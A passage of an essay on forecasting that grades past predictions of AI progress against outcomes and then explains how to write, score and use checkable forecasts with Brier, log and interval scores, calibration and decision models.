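| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025, a forecast that Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Scores passed 50% less than a year after the forecast.

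Past scores on MATH were little help to forecasters because the benchmark was new and researchers had tried only a few systems on it. The best score was 6.9%, so a forecast of 12.7%, nearly double that, wasn't obviously too low. A reader suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On one of them, Lambada, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

The size of the MATH error also depended on the deadline. Google's Minerva system, which scored 50.3%, came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had fallen due a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. But the deadline doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast.

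Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. For MATH, he had looked at the overall trend and listed possible improvements, such as larger models and better prompts, with a rough gain for each. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. Two questions are too few to establish that the method works, but it gave him a reason to expect further gains without relying on a very short record.

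### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record on general forecasting questions. On the 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

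| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On each of the three questions, the experts gave a probability two to three and a half times as high as the superforecasters did. If the three results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But the same language models were improving on all three benchmarks, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and the true ratio is probably nearer to 3 to 1 than to 17 to 1.

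Part of the gap may come from how recent each group's information was. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt thought they had failed to predict Minerva, while some experts may have seen the result before submitting. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round. One release can multiply the best score by seven, so a forecast only a few weeks old can be based on an outdated score.

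AI researchers haven't always been too cautious. In a 2016 survey, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that, taken together, they had got the pace "just right".

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By 2025, forecasters had more data and a faster trend that had started in 2024. A survey asked for forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and the last from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

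| Benchmark | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 81% |

These forecasts were fairly good. Two were too low, one was too high, and one was almost exact. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

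Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
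| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% task time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast, made in August 2025, was higher than most but lower than the survey's median for a date one year earlier. He also expected 97% in 2030, and AI came close to that figure more than three years early.

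Todd underestimated how fast the odds of a correct answer would rise. He allowed four years for the score to go from 32% to 97%, which is about six doublings of the odds, or one and a half a year. The actual score rose from about 40% to 94% between the end of 2025 and September 2026, which is four and a half doublings in roughly nine months.

He gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its earlier pace, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two. He had also been thinking in percentage points, even though steady progress can double a score from 2% to 4% in the time it later takes to double it from 10% to 20%.

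Thinking in percentage points is a mistake whichever trend holds. Splitting the difference between the two trends was more defensible, since 18 months of fast progress don't prove that giving them equal odds was unreasonable at the start. It became harder to justify once another year of data supported the faster trend. Todd changed his approach by the end of 2025 and found that his later forecasts were more accurate. His forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon also looked on track in October 2026.

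The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had a plausible argument for expecting a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to solve problems that need new ideas, but that gap didn't appear.

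Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though by Todd's account only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. That rule comes from short forecasts, so it isn't a good reason to stretch a leader's five-year forecast to five to 15 years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. It estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of a human brain, and how fast the available computation would grow. The forecast date was when the available computation would reach the amount needed, and the central estimate fell in the 2050s.

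In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later data. The important quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected better algorithms to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

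A simplified calculation shows how much each input mattered. Alexander puts the gap between the systems of 2020 and AGI in the model at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If growth is a constant factor of g per year, closing that gap takes 12/log₁₀(g) years.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
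| Actual growth in computation, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's computation, actual progress in algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both actual figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes nine of the ten years. A similar correction had a similar effect on the full model, which is more complicated. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI's contribution to its own development, gave a median of 2043. John Crox put the later data into it, and the median moved to 2030.

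Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can directly optimise for a narrow test but not for something as broad as AGI. Using the study's rate unchanged would have cut the 22 years to 18. The larger problem was that the study measured a real long-run trend, but on a different kind of task from the one she was forecasting. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching an old image classifier was an easy one.

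Readers of Astral Codex Ten also discussed whether forecasters had an unconscious bias towards late dates. Such a bias might have influenced which way Cotra adjusted the rate, and she wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about it. She had also said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist pointed to this weakness at the time.

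The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, attributed some of this overconfidence to the model's use of single numbers for important inputs that should have been ranges.

Nobody can yet check the model's main forecast date, because AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander's comparison tests the growth rates but not the anchors' estimates of how much computation AGI needs. If AGI needs a thousand times more computation than the anchors estimate, it would arrive about three years later at the corrected growth rate, compared with more than five years later at Cotra's original rate.

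### The graded predictions of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Its timeline was based on a fast recent trend, which its authors expected to speed up further. The scenario described the single path they considered most likely, but their median dates for these developments were later.

The authors, who work as the AI Futures Project, graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026. The last row below comes from Todd.

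| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though the figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting categories equally gave 58 to 66%, while weighting predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The coding time horizon can be read as either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind it, because the graph in the original scenario contained an error.

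By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario's predictions about governments and the public were less accurate. It predicted that by mid-2026 China would bring its AI projects together and the leading American company would greatly improve its security, but the authors saw little sign of either. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) found a similar pattern in a well-known 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. The essay's only clearly wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. Trends in AI ability are a weak guide to how governments and competitors will respond.

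In August, the authors also estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind the scenario's schedule. METR then published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the probability of an effect this large had been below 4%.

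Part of this reversal may be a real speed-up, and part must come from replacing rough estimates with METR's analysis of internal data. Either way, the earlier grade on this measure was much less certain than it looked. In August, Eli Lifland wrote that he was glad to have chosen a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, later than the December 2028 date the group's 2025 model gave. In November, he and his colleagues expected a more advanced system, able to replace all of a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

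The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but swings of a year or more within months suggest that any one of these medians should be given with a wide range.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

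AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. One came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses all came from famous people:

- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by about 2021.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025.
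- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The site features the predictions that drew the most attention, so one in five isn't a typical success rate. The successful prediction was about a test, while the others all required AI to do nearly everything in a job or field, or employers to reorganise work around it.

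Amodei disputes that his March 2025 forecast for about six months ahead was wrong. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* quotes him saying in October that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies Anthropic works with. His original forecast was not limited to these companies. A leading developer may reach a milestone well before the average employer, so forecasters need to specify whose adoption they are predicting. In January 2026, he said that AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of what software engineers do, a window that runs to January 2027.

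*AI 2027* was more accurate about agents than Altman was. It predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to find wide use, while specialised coding agents began to change programming. The AI Futures Project judged this prediction broadly correct.

Predictions of specific events also fail often, even when a field is moving faster than expected. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions for the following year and then grades them. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed.

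### How much these results prove

A list of benchmarks on which forecasters were too low looks like strong evidence, but the errors have common causes. One new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science together. If n forecast errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are still worth less than 1.7. Forecasts from different years add more. Since 2021 there have been perhaps two separate surprises, the jump in language models around 2022 and the faster progress since 2024, and the forecasts for 2023 and 2025 in between were often reasonable.

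Two surprises in the same direction are a good reason to allow more room for fast progress, particularly in the upper half of a range, but they are poor grounds for multiplying every AI forecast by a fixed correction. Most of the graded forecasts looked only one or two years ahead, so they are weak evidence about forecasts that look five or ten years ahead.

Adjusting economic forecasts based on the errors in benchmark forecasts would be especially risky. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, even though AI companies' revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI grew faster than expected.

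In programming, measures of AI's ability and usefulness can differ widely. A METR trial found that the AI coding tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR finding that AI sped people up by 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated their speed-up at about four times. Some of that difference comes from newer tools and different workplaces, and some probably from staff overestimating the benefit.

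The gap between benchmark scores and economic effects may also close suddenly. Suppose a job has ten steps, an AI system must get all of them right without help, and its errors are independent. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the job 11% of the time. At 95% a step it completes 60% of jobs, and at 99% it completes 90%. An employer could see little use for such a system through years of rising scores, then find it worth using after one more improvement. Real jobs also allow for checking and correction, which could make the system useful sooner, while liability rules or slow reorganisation could delay its use. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to expect little change in employment over the next year and still need a much wider range for the next five.

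## Making forecasts that can be checked

People who graded old predictions often had to guess what the forecaster had meant. A checkable forecast avoids most of this guessing by naming a quantity or event, a date, a probability or range, and the source that will be used to determine the outcome. A careless choice of any of these can still cause disputes later.

### From a vague prediction to a checkable one

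Suppose at the end of 2026 a transport planner says electric buses will soon be common in her city, where they make up 12% of the fleet. "Common" could mean a large share of the buses the city owns, of the buses on the road on a normal day, or of the distance buses cover. These shares can differ a lot if the city keeps its electric buses in reserve. The planner chooses the share of registered buses and decides that hybrids don't count.

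She picks 40% as the threshold. The fleet would almost certainly pass 13% and almost certainly miss 95%, so neither threshold would test her judgement. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* reports that Tetlock, Horowitz and Hermann recommended questions about events judged in advance to have a probability between 10 and 90%.

The date has to be one for which data will exist. In 1980, someone forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. When researchers checked this for Open Philanthropy, they found figures for other years but not for 2000, so they had to guess. The planner's city publishes a register of its fleet as of 31 December each year, so she chooses 31 December 2031. She also specifies that the forecast will be checked against the first edition covering that date, so that later corrections can't change the result.

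To choose a probability, she looks at the ratio of electric buses to all others. This ratio has grown by 40% a year recently and by 20% a year over the longer record. The faster rate would take the electric share to 42% in 2031, and the slower one would take it to 25%. She doubts that the recent rate will last, and puts the probability that the share will pass 40% at 35%.

Finally, the forecaster needs a rule in case the measure changes or is discontinued. METR's new set of tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, although the model hadn't changed, so she has to specify which tasks count when forecasting that measure. Agencies also sometimes stop collecting a figure before a long forecast comes due.

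| Part | The planner's choice |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of registered city buses that run only on batteries |
| Threshold | At least 40% |
| Date | 31 December 2031 |
| Source | First edition of the city's fleet register to cover that date |
| Probability | 35% |
| If the definition changes | Recalculate the share under the 2026 definition |
| If the register ends | Use vehicle-licensing records |
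| If neither is possible | A named judge decides by June 2032 or declares the forecast void |

Writing forecasting questions that can be checked takes some skill, and forecasters can get help from people who do it professionally. Forecasters who don't have time can still record a vague expectation, as long as they accept that it may be impossible to grade.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. The best-known one comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which dealt with weather forecasts. In its usual form today, the Brier score is

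(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Lower scores are better for both. Some writers reverse the signs so that higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats scores as losses.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
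|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both rules reward honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the Brier score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. The expected log score, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also smallest when p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score.

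Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property, such as scoring a forecast by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The table shows the score that the planner, who believes the probability is 35%, should expect under each rule.

| She states | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.350 | Infinite | 0.350 |
| 10% | 0.290 | 0.87 | 0.380 |
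| 35% | 0.228 | 0.65 | 0.455 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.500 |

Under the distance rule, she does best by claiming the event is impossible. A prize for the single best score in a contest can also encourage exaggeration, even if the scoring rule is proper, because someone who exaggerates has a better chance of coming first.

The two proper rules, the Brier score and the log score, differ most for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, while their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The log score is therefore better for comparing forecasts of rare risks, but a single 0% forecast for an event that then happens makes a forecaster's average log score infinite.

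### Scoring a range

A range should be narrow and should contain the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score combines the two. Written as a loss, it is

width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

where α is the probability the forecaster gave to a miss. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point of a miss costs as much as ten points of width. The next table scores three 80% ranges for the invented index in five years' time.

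| Range | Outcome 215 | Outcome 250 | Outcome 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230–265 | 185 | 35 | 385 |
| 205–285 | 80 | 80 | 230 |
| 150–400 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The narrow range wins only if it contains the outcome or misses it by less than 4.5 points. The widest range is safe but scores badly in ordinary cases, so a forecaster can't get a good average score by making every range very wide.

Judging ranges by width and coverage separately can be misleading. Gneiting and Raftery tested three ways of setting 95% ranges on 100,000 simulated forecasts, and the ranges from each contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges, 3.79 wide on average, scored 10.64, while a method averaging 4.00 scored 9.55 (lower is better). The narrowest method scored worse because it shrank its range to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain.

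If a quantity grows by doubling, the forecaster should score the range in doublings. An 80% range of 15 to 125 hours for an AI system's time horizon is about 3.1 doublings wide. Outcomes of 7.5 and 250 hours each miss the range by one doubling, so both receive a penalty of 13.1. If the score used hours instead, the penalty would be 185 for the low outcome and 1,360 for the high one, which would give forecasters a strong reason to stretch the top of the range.

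### Calibration and the baseline

To measure calibration, a forecaster groups past forecasts by stated probability and checks whether the events in each group happened about that often. This takes many forecasts. With twenty forecasts at 70%, it would be unsurprising for anywhere from 10 to 18 of the events to happen. Distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 80% at two standard errors takes about 84 forecasts, and more if the outcomes tend to move together.

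Good calibration is not enough. Suppose two people forecast the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. The first gives every event a 30% chance. The second gives 60 of them a 10% chance and the other 40 a 60% chance, and 6 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separated likely events from unlikely ones. The first has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.15 (lower is better).

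The first forecaster's method makes a natural baseline. A skill score measures how much of the baseline's loss a forecaster has removed, and for the Brier score it is

1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

The second forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or 29%. A score of zero means the forecaster matched the baseline, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse.

A raw score can look excellent because the questions were easy. If only 5% of a set of events happen, assigning each one a 5% chance gives a Brier score of 0.0475, so a forecaster who scores 0.06 does worse than that simple rule. People who forecast sports or the weather may score better than people who forecast new social movements, without being better forecasters.

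For a trend, the baseline can be "no change" or "same rate as before", with a range based on that rule's past errors. The forecaster should record the baseline on the same day as the forecast, because it's tempting to choose a weak one later. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which measure improvement over a baseline, generally aren't proper even when the raw score is, so a forecaster may be able to gain by misreporting. Murphy showed in 1973 that this gain becomes negligible with many independent forecasts, but anyone who pays forecasters by results should still base the payment on the raw score.

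### What explicit forecasts are good for

In February 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They said the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The person who wrote that phrase meant odds of three to one against success, but a president could easily have read it as better than even.

The rest of the memorandum could encourage that reading. It said that the air attack, the parachute drop and the landing should each succeed if certain conditions held. It also said that, without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually defeat the invading force. If each of the three military stages had an 80% chance of success and there was a 50% chance of an uprising or reinforcements, all independently, the whole plan would have had a 26% chance. These numbers are invented, but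 they show that a plan can have a poor chance overall even when its parts are judged favourably. Readers need numerical probabilities to do this calculation.

The forecast would have needed more than a number to be checkable. The Joint Chiefs set no date for "ultimate success" and added that the plan might contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow even if it fell short at first. They were also judging a plan to land near the port of Trinidad, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, but the April invasion took place at the Bay of Pigs. A properly written forecast would have named the landing site, so someone would have had to ask for a new forecast when the site changed.

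Explicit forecasts also give people a record to learn from. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined forecasts on two public websites, PredictionBook and Metaculus. Newer and less dedicated forecasters were often overconfident. People also overestimated the chance that events would happen, and this bias seemed larger when there was more time until the question closed. The PredictionBook data weakly suggested that people improved as they made more predictions, but those who kept going may have been better to begin with.

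Experiments avoid that problem. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, Tetlock and his colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a short course in probabilistic reasoning. The course took less than an hour, and over four years it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with untrained participants, enough to lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18. Most of the project's questions closed within six months, so the benefit for five-year forecasts is unknown. The experiment also tested training, so it doesn't show whether being scored makes people better forecasters.

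### Testing two trends against each other

When two people believe in different trends, they can write down what each trend predicts for several dates and compare the log scores once the outcomes are known. For a quantity such as the index, the log score is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the difference between two forecasts' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one forecast than under the other. The same number can therefore be used to grade the forecasters and to update the weights on their trends.

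The next table applies this to the index, with yearly noise of 10 points and both growth rates treated as exact. The last column is for the case where the index exactly matches the recent trend's forecast.

| Years ahead | Long-run trend | Recent trend | Bayes factor for the recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 214 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 215 | 242 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 225 | 270 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 240 | 312 | 26 |

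Even if the recent trend predicts the first year's outcome exactly, that is weak evidence for it. A forecaster who wants evidence that favors one trend over the other by a factor of 20 has to wait more than seven years, which is too long for most medium-term decisions. Four similar series with independent noise would give as much evidence in two years as one series gives in eight.

The two sides should therefore look for quantities for which their forecasts soon differ by more than the noise. The planner's two growth rates imply that electric buses will make up either 21% or 16% of the fleet after two years. A count of registered buses has almost no measurement error, although one large delivery could still move the share by several points. Orders not yet delivered might reveal the difference even sooner.

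### Objections and replies

Questions with clear answers may miss what people care about. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of its forecasts about grants were imprecise, because stating the most important factors precisely was nearly impossible or would take too many resources. The planner may want to know whether electric buses will improve the service, which is only loosely related to their share of the fleet.

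When no single statistic shows whether a service has improved, a planner could forecast several rough measures, such as breakdowns, running costs and passenger complaints. She could also name three judges who will decide in 2032 whether the service has improved, give them written criteria, and forecast the majority's verdict. She should first ask them to judge a few past cases separately. If they often disagree, the criteria need more work. Using judges adds a source of error, because she is then partly forecasting their opinions, but it makes it possible to score questions for which no statistic exists.

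A more practical problem is that few medium-term forecasts come due in a career. Someone who makes one five-year forecast a year for 30 years will see about 25 settled, far fewer than the 84 needed to tell a success rate of 70% from one of 80%. Making ten a year would help, though forecasts about the same field often fail together.

Intermediate milestones give earlier feedback. Suppose the planner sets a milestone of 19% electric buses by the end of 2028. She thinks the city has an 80% chance of reaching the milestone if it will pass 40% by 2031, and a 30% chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, her forecast of 35% should rise to 59% if the city reaches the milestone and fall to 13% if it doesn't. She would learn nothing from a milestone that is equally likely either way, however easy it is to measure. Even a good milestone mostly tests the early part of the forecast, so a forecaster with a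 good two-year record may still misjudge when growth will slow.

Forecasts can also change behaviour. If the planner publishes her forecast of 35% and the council responds by funding more electric buses, the share may pass 40% because of her forecast. She can allow for this with conditional forecasts, such as 60% if the council approves the funding by 2028 and 20% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast of 35% then implies a 37.5% chance of funding, and she can check whether she believes that. She can score only the forecast whose condition is met. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the funding, because a council may be more likely to fund buses when the programme is already going well.

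Vipul Naik (2014) argued in *Claim* that asking people for numbers on a subject they haven't thought through can give "a fake sense of precision with little accuracy". For AI, he preferred scenarios, which describe several possible futures in detail and list early signs that show which one is happening. For the distant future, he suggested writing new scenarios for each period of 10 to 15 years.

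Naik's point is strongest for quick surveys about distant events. He still favoured recording numerical forecasts for the near and medium term, where people can learn from their errors. A reader asked why anyone would have to choose between scenarios and numerical forecasts. Forecasters don't seem to have to, since they can use a scenario's early signs as milestones and give each one a probability. They can also round to the nearest 5%, give a range, and show how much the forecast changes when an important assumption does. Replacing 35% with "unlikely" removes the false precision, but it makes the uncertainty harder to see without reducing it.

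Others doubt that complex systems are worth trying to forecast. The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested that when people can't see what is coming, "perhaps it is better not to try". Tetlock, Horowitz and Hermann replied that even complex systems have parts that can be predicted. Scoring forecasts is the most direct way to find those parts.

### When short forecasts are worth more than long ones

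Even an accurate long forecast may not be worth much if people can change their plans as they go. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, built a model to compare the value of short-run and long-run forecasts. In each period, a decision-maker chooses a level of activity, X, and the best level, θ, depends on conditions. Her loss in that period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − X_previous)²

The first term penalises being badly suited to current conditions, and the second penalises changing course. Because the change is squared, one large adjustment adds a bigger penalty than several small ones that add up to the same amount. This gives her a reason to prepare early, which should favour long-run forecasts.

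In every period, she receives a new forecast of θ for each future period and combines it with her earlier forecasts for that period. Her best choice is a weighted average of her existing plan, her estimate of current conditions and her estimates of future conditions. The weights below follow from Millner and Heyen's formula if she values each period's loss at 95% of the previous period's.

| Cost of change (α) | Existing plan | Current conditions | 1–4 periods ahead | 5 or more periods ahead |
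|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 58% | 19% | 21% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 7% | 14% | 5% |

Millner and Heyen consider an adjustment cost of α = 3 fairly large, because plans then follow less than about a tenth of the variation in conditions. Higher adjustment costs make a planner look further ahead, but they mainly make her keep her existing plan.

They then asked where more accurate forecasts would help most. If each forecast is considered alone, improving long-run forecasts can look more valuable, because the long run is more uncertain and a warning about it leaves more time to adjust. With α = 3 and uncertainty that grows fairly quickly with the horizon, a small improvement in accuracy ten periods ahead is worth 2.4 times as much under their formula as the same improvement one period ahead.

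The result reverses once the model includes later forecasts. Suppose an early forecast of a given date has an error variance of 4 and a later, independent one has a variance of 1. Combining them gives a variance of 0.8, so the early forecast improves the final estimate only slightly. Millner and Heyen gave the decision-maker a hypothetical fixed amount of accuracy to divide among horizons. She put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when changing course was very expensive. This allocation reflects only the benefits of accuracy, since the model doesn't include the cost of improving a forecast.

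A "period" in the model is the time between forecast updates. With quarterly updates, four periods are one year, and a five-year forecast is 20 periods ahead. With annual updates, the four most valuable periods cover much of the medium term, so the model doesn't imply that medium-term forecasts are useless. But it suggests that a planner who can adjust every quarter should put more effort into forecasting the next year well.

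The model's conclusion fits a city that replaces a twelfth of its buses every year. The city can buy a few more or fewer electric buses as evidence arrives, so it gains from revising its forecast often. A farmer can't switch crops after planting if the weather turns out badly, and the American Economic Association notes that farmers need a reliable forecast at the start of the season.

Frequent revision can also reduce profits. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) simulated a seller who places and cancels orders before knowing demand. Forecasts that changed less from one period to the next gave higher average profits under every ordering strategy except waiting until the last moment. A planner can limit this loss by updating the forecast on a regular schedule but changing the plan only when the expected gain exceeds the cost of the change.

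It also helps to forecast the path, not only the end point. *The Value of Perfect Endpoint Forecasts for Offshore-Wind Thermal Firming* (2026) examines hourly decisions about backup power for wind farms. A perfect forecast of conditions six hours ahead can be worth less than one for the next hour, because it doesn't cover the hours in between. If the forecast covers every hour up to the end point, extending it never makes it less valuable. This is another reason for the planner to give yearly figures up to 2031.

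Several of the model's assumptions limit its conclusion. It treats forecasts that are too high and too low as equally bad, so it doesn't cover cases where an error in one direction would be disastrous. It assumes that the decision-maker's actions don't affect the conditions she is forecasting. Millner and Heyen think this is reasonable for a town adapting to climate change but not for the world deciding how much to emit. The model also treats conditions in different periods as independent, so it leaves out how next year's figure can help a forecaster tell which of two trends is right.

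Most importantly, the decision-maker can adjust to new evidence. Suppose the city is considering a charging depot that costs 100 and has no other use. The depot will be worth 250 if electric buses pass 40% of the fleet and nothing otherwise. If the probability of passing 40% is 35%, building now has an expected loss of 12.5. If the city instead waits for the 2028 milestone and builds only if the probability rises to 59%, its expected gain is 22.5, ignoring the cost of delay. Waiting for short-run evidence is more valuable because the city can't undo the decision to build.

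But if the only suitable land is for sale this year, the city can't wait for later forecasts. It has to rely on its current five-year forecast, so making that forecast more accurate could be worth a lot. The city might also be able to split the decision by buying the land now and deciding about the depot in 2028. If the land costs 10 on top of the 100 for the depot, splitting the decision has an expected gain of 12.5, even if the land is worthless without the depot.
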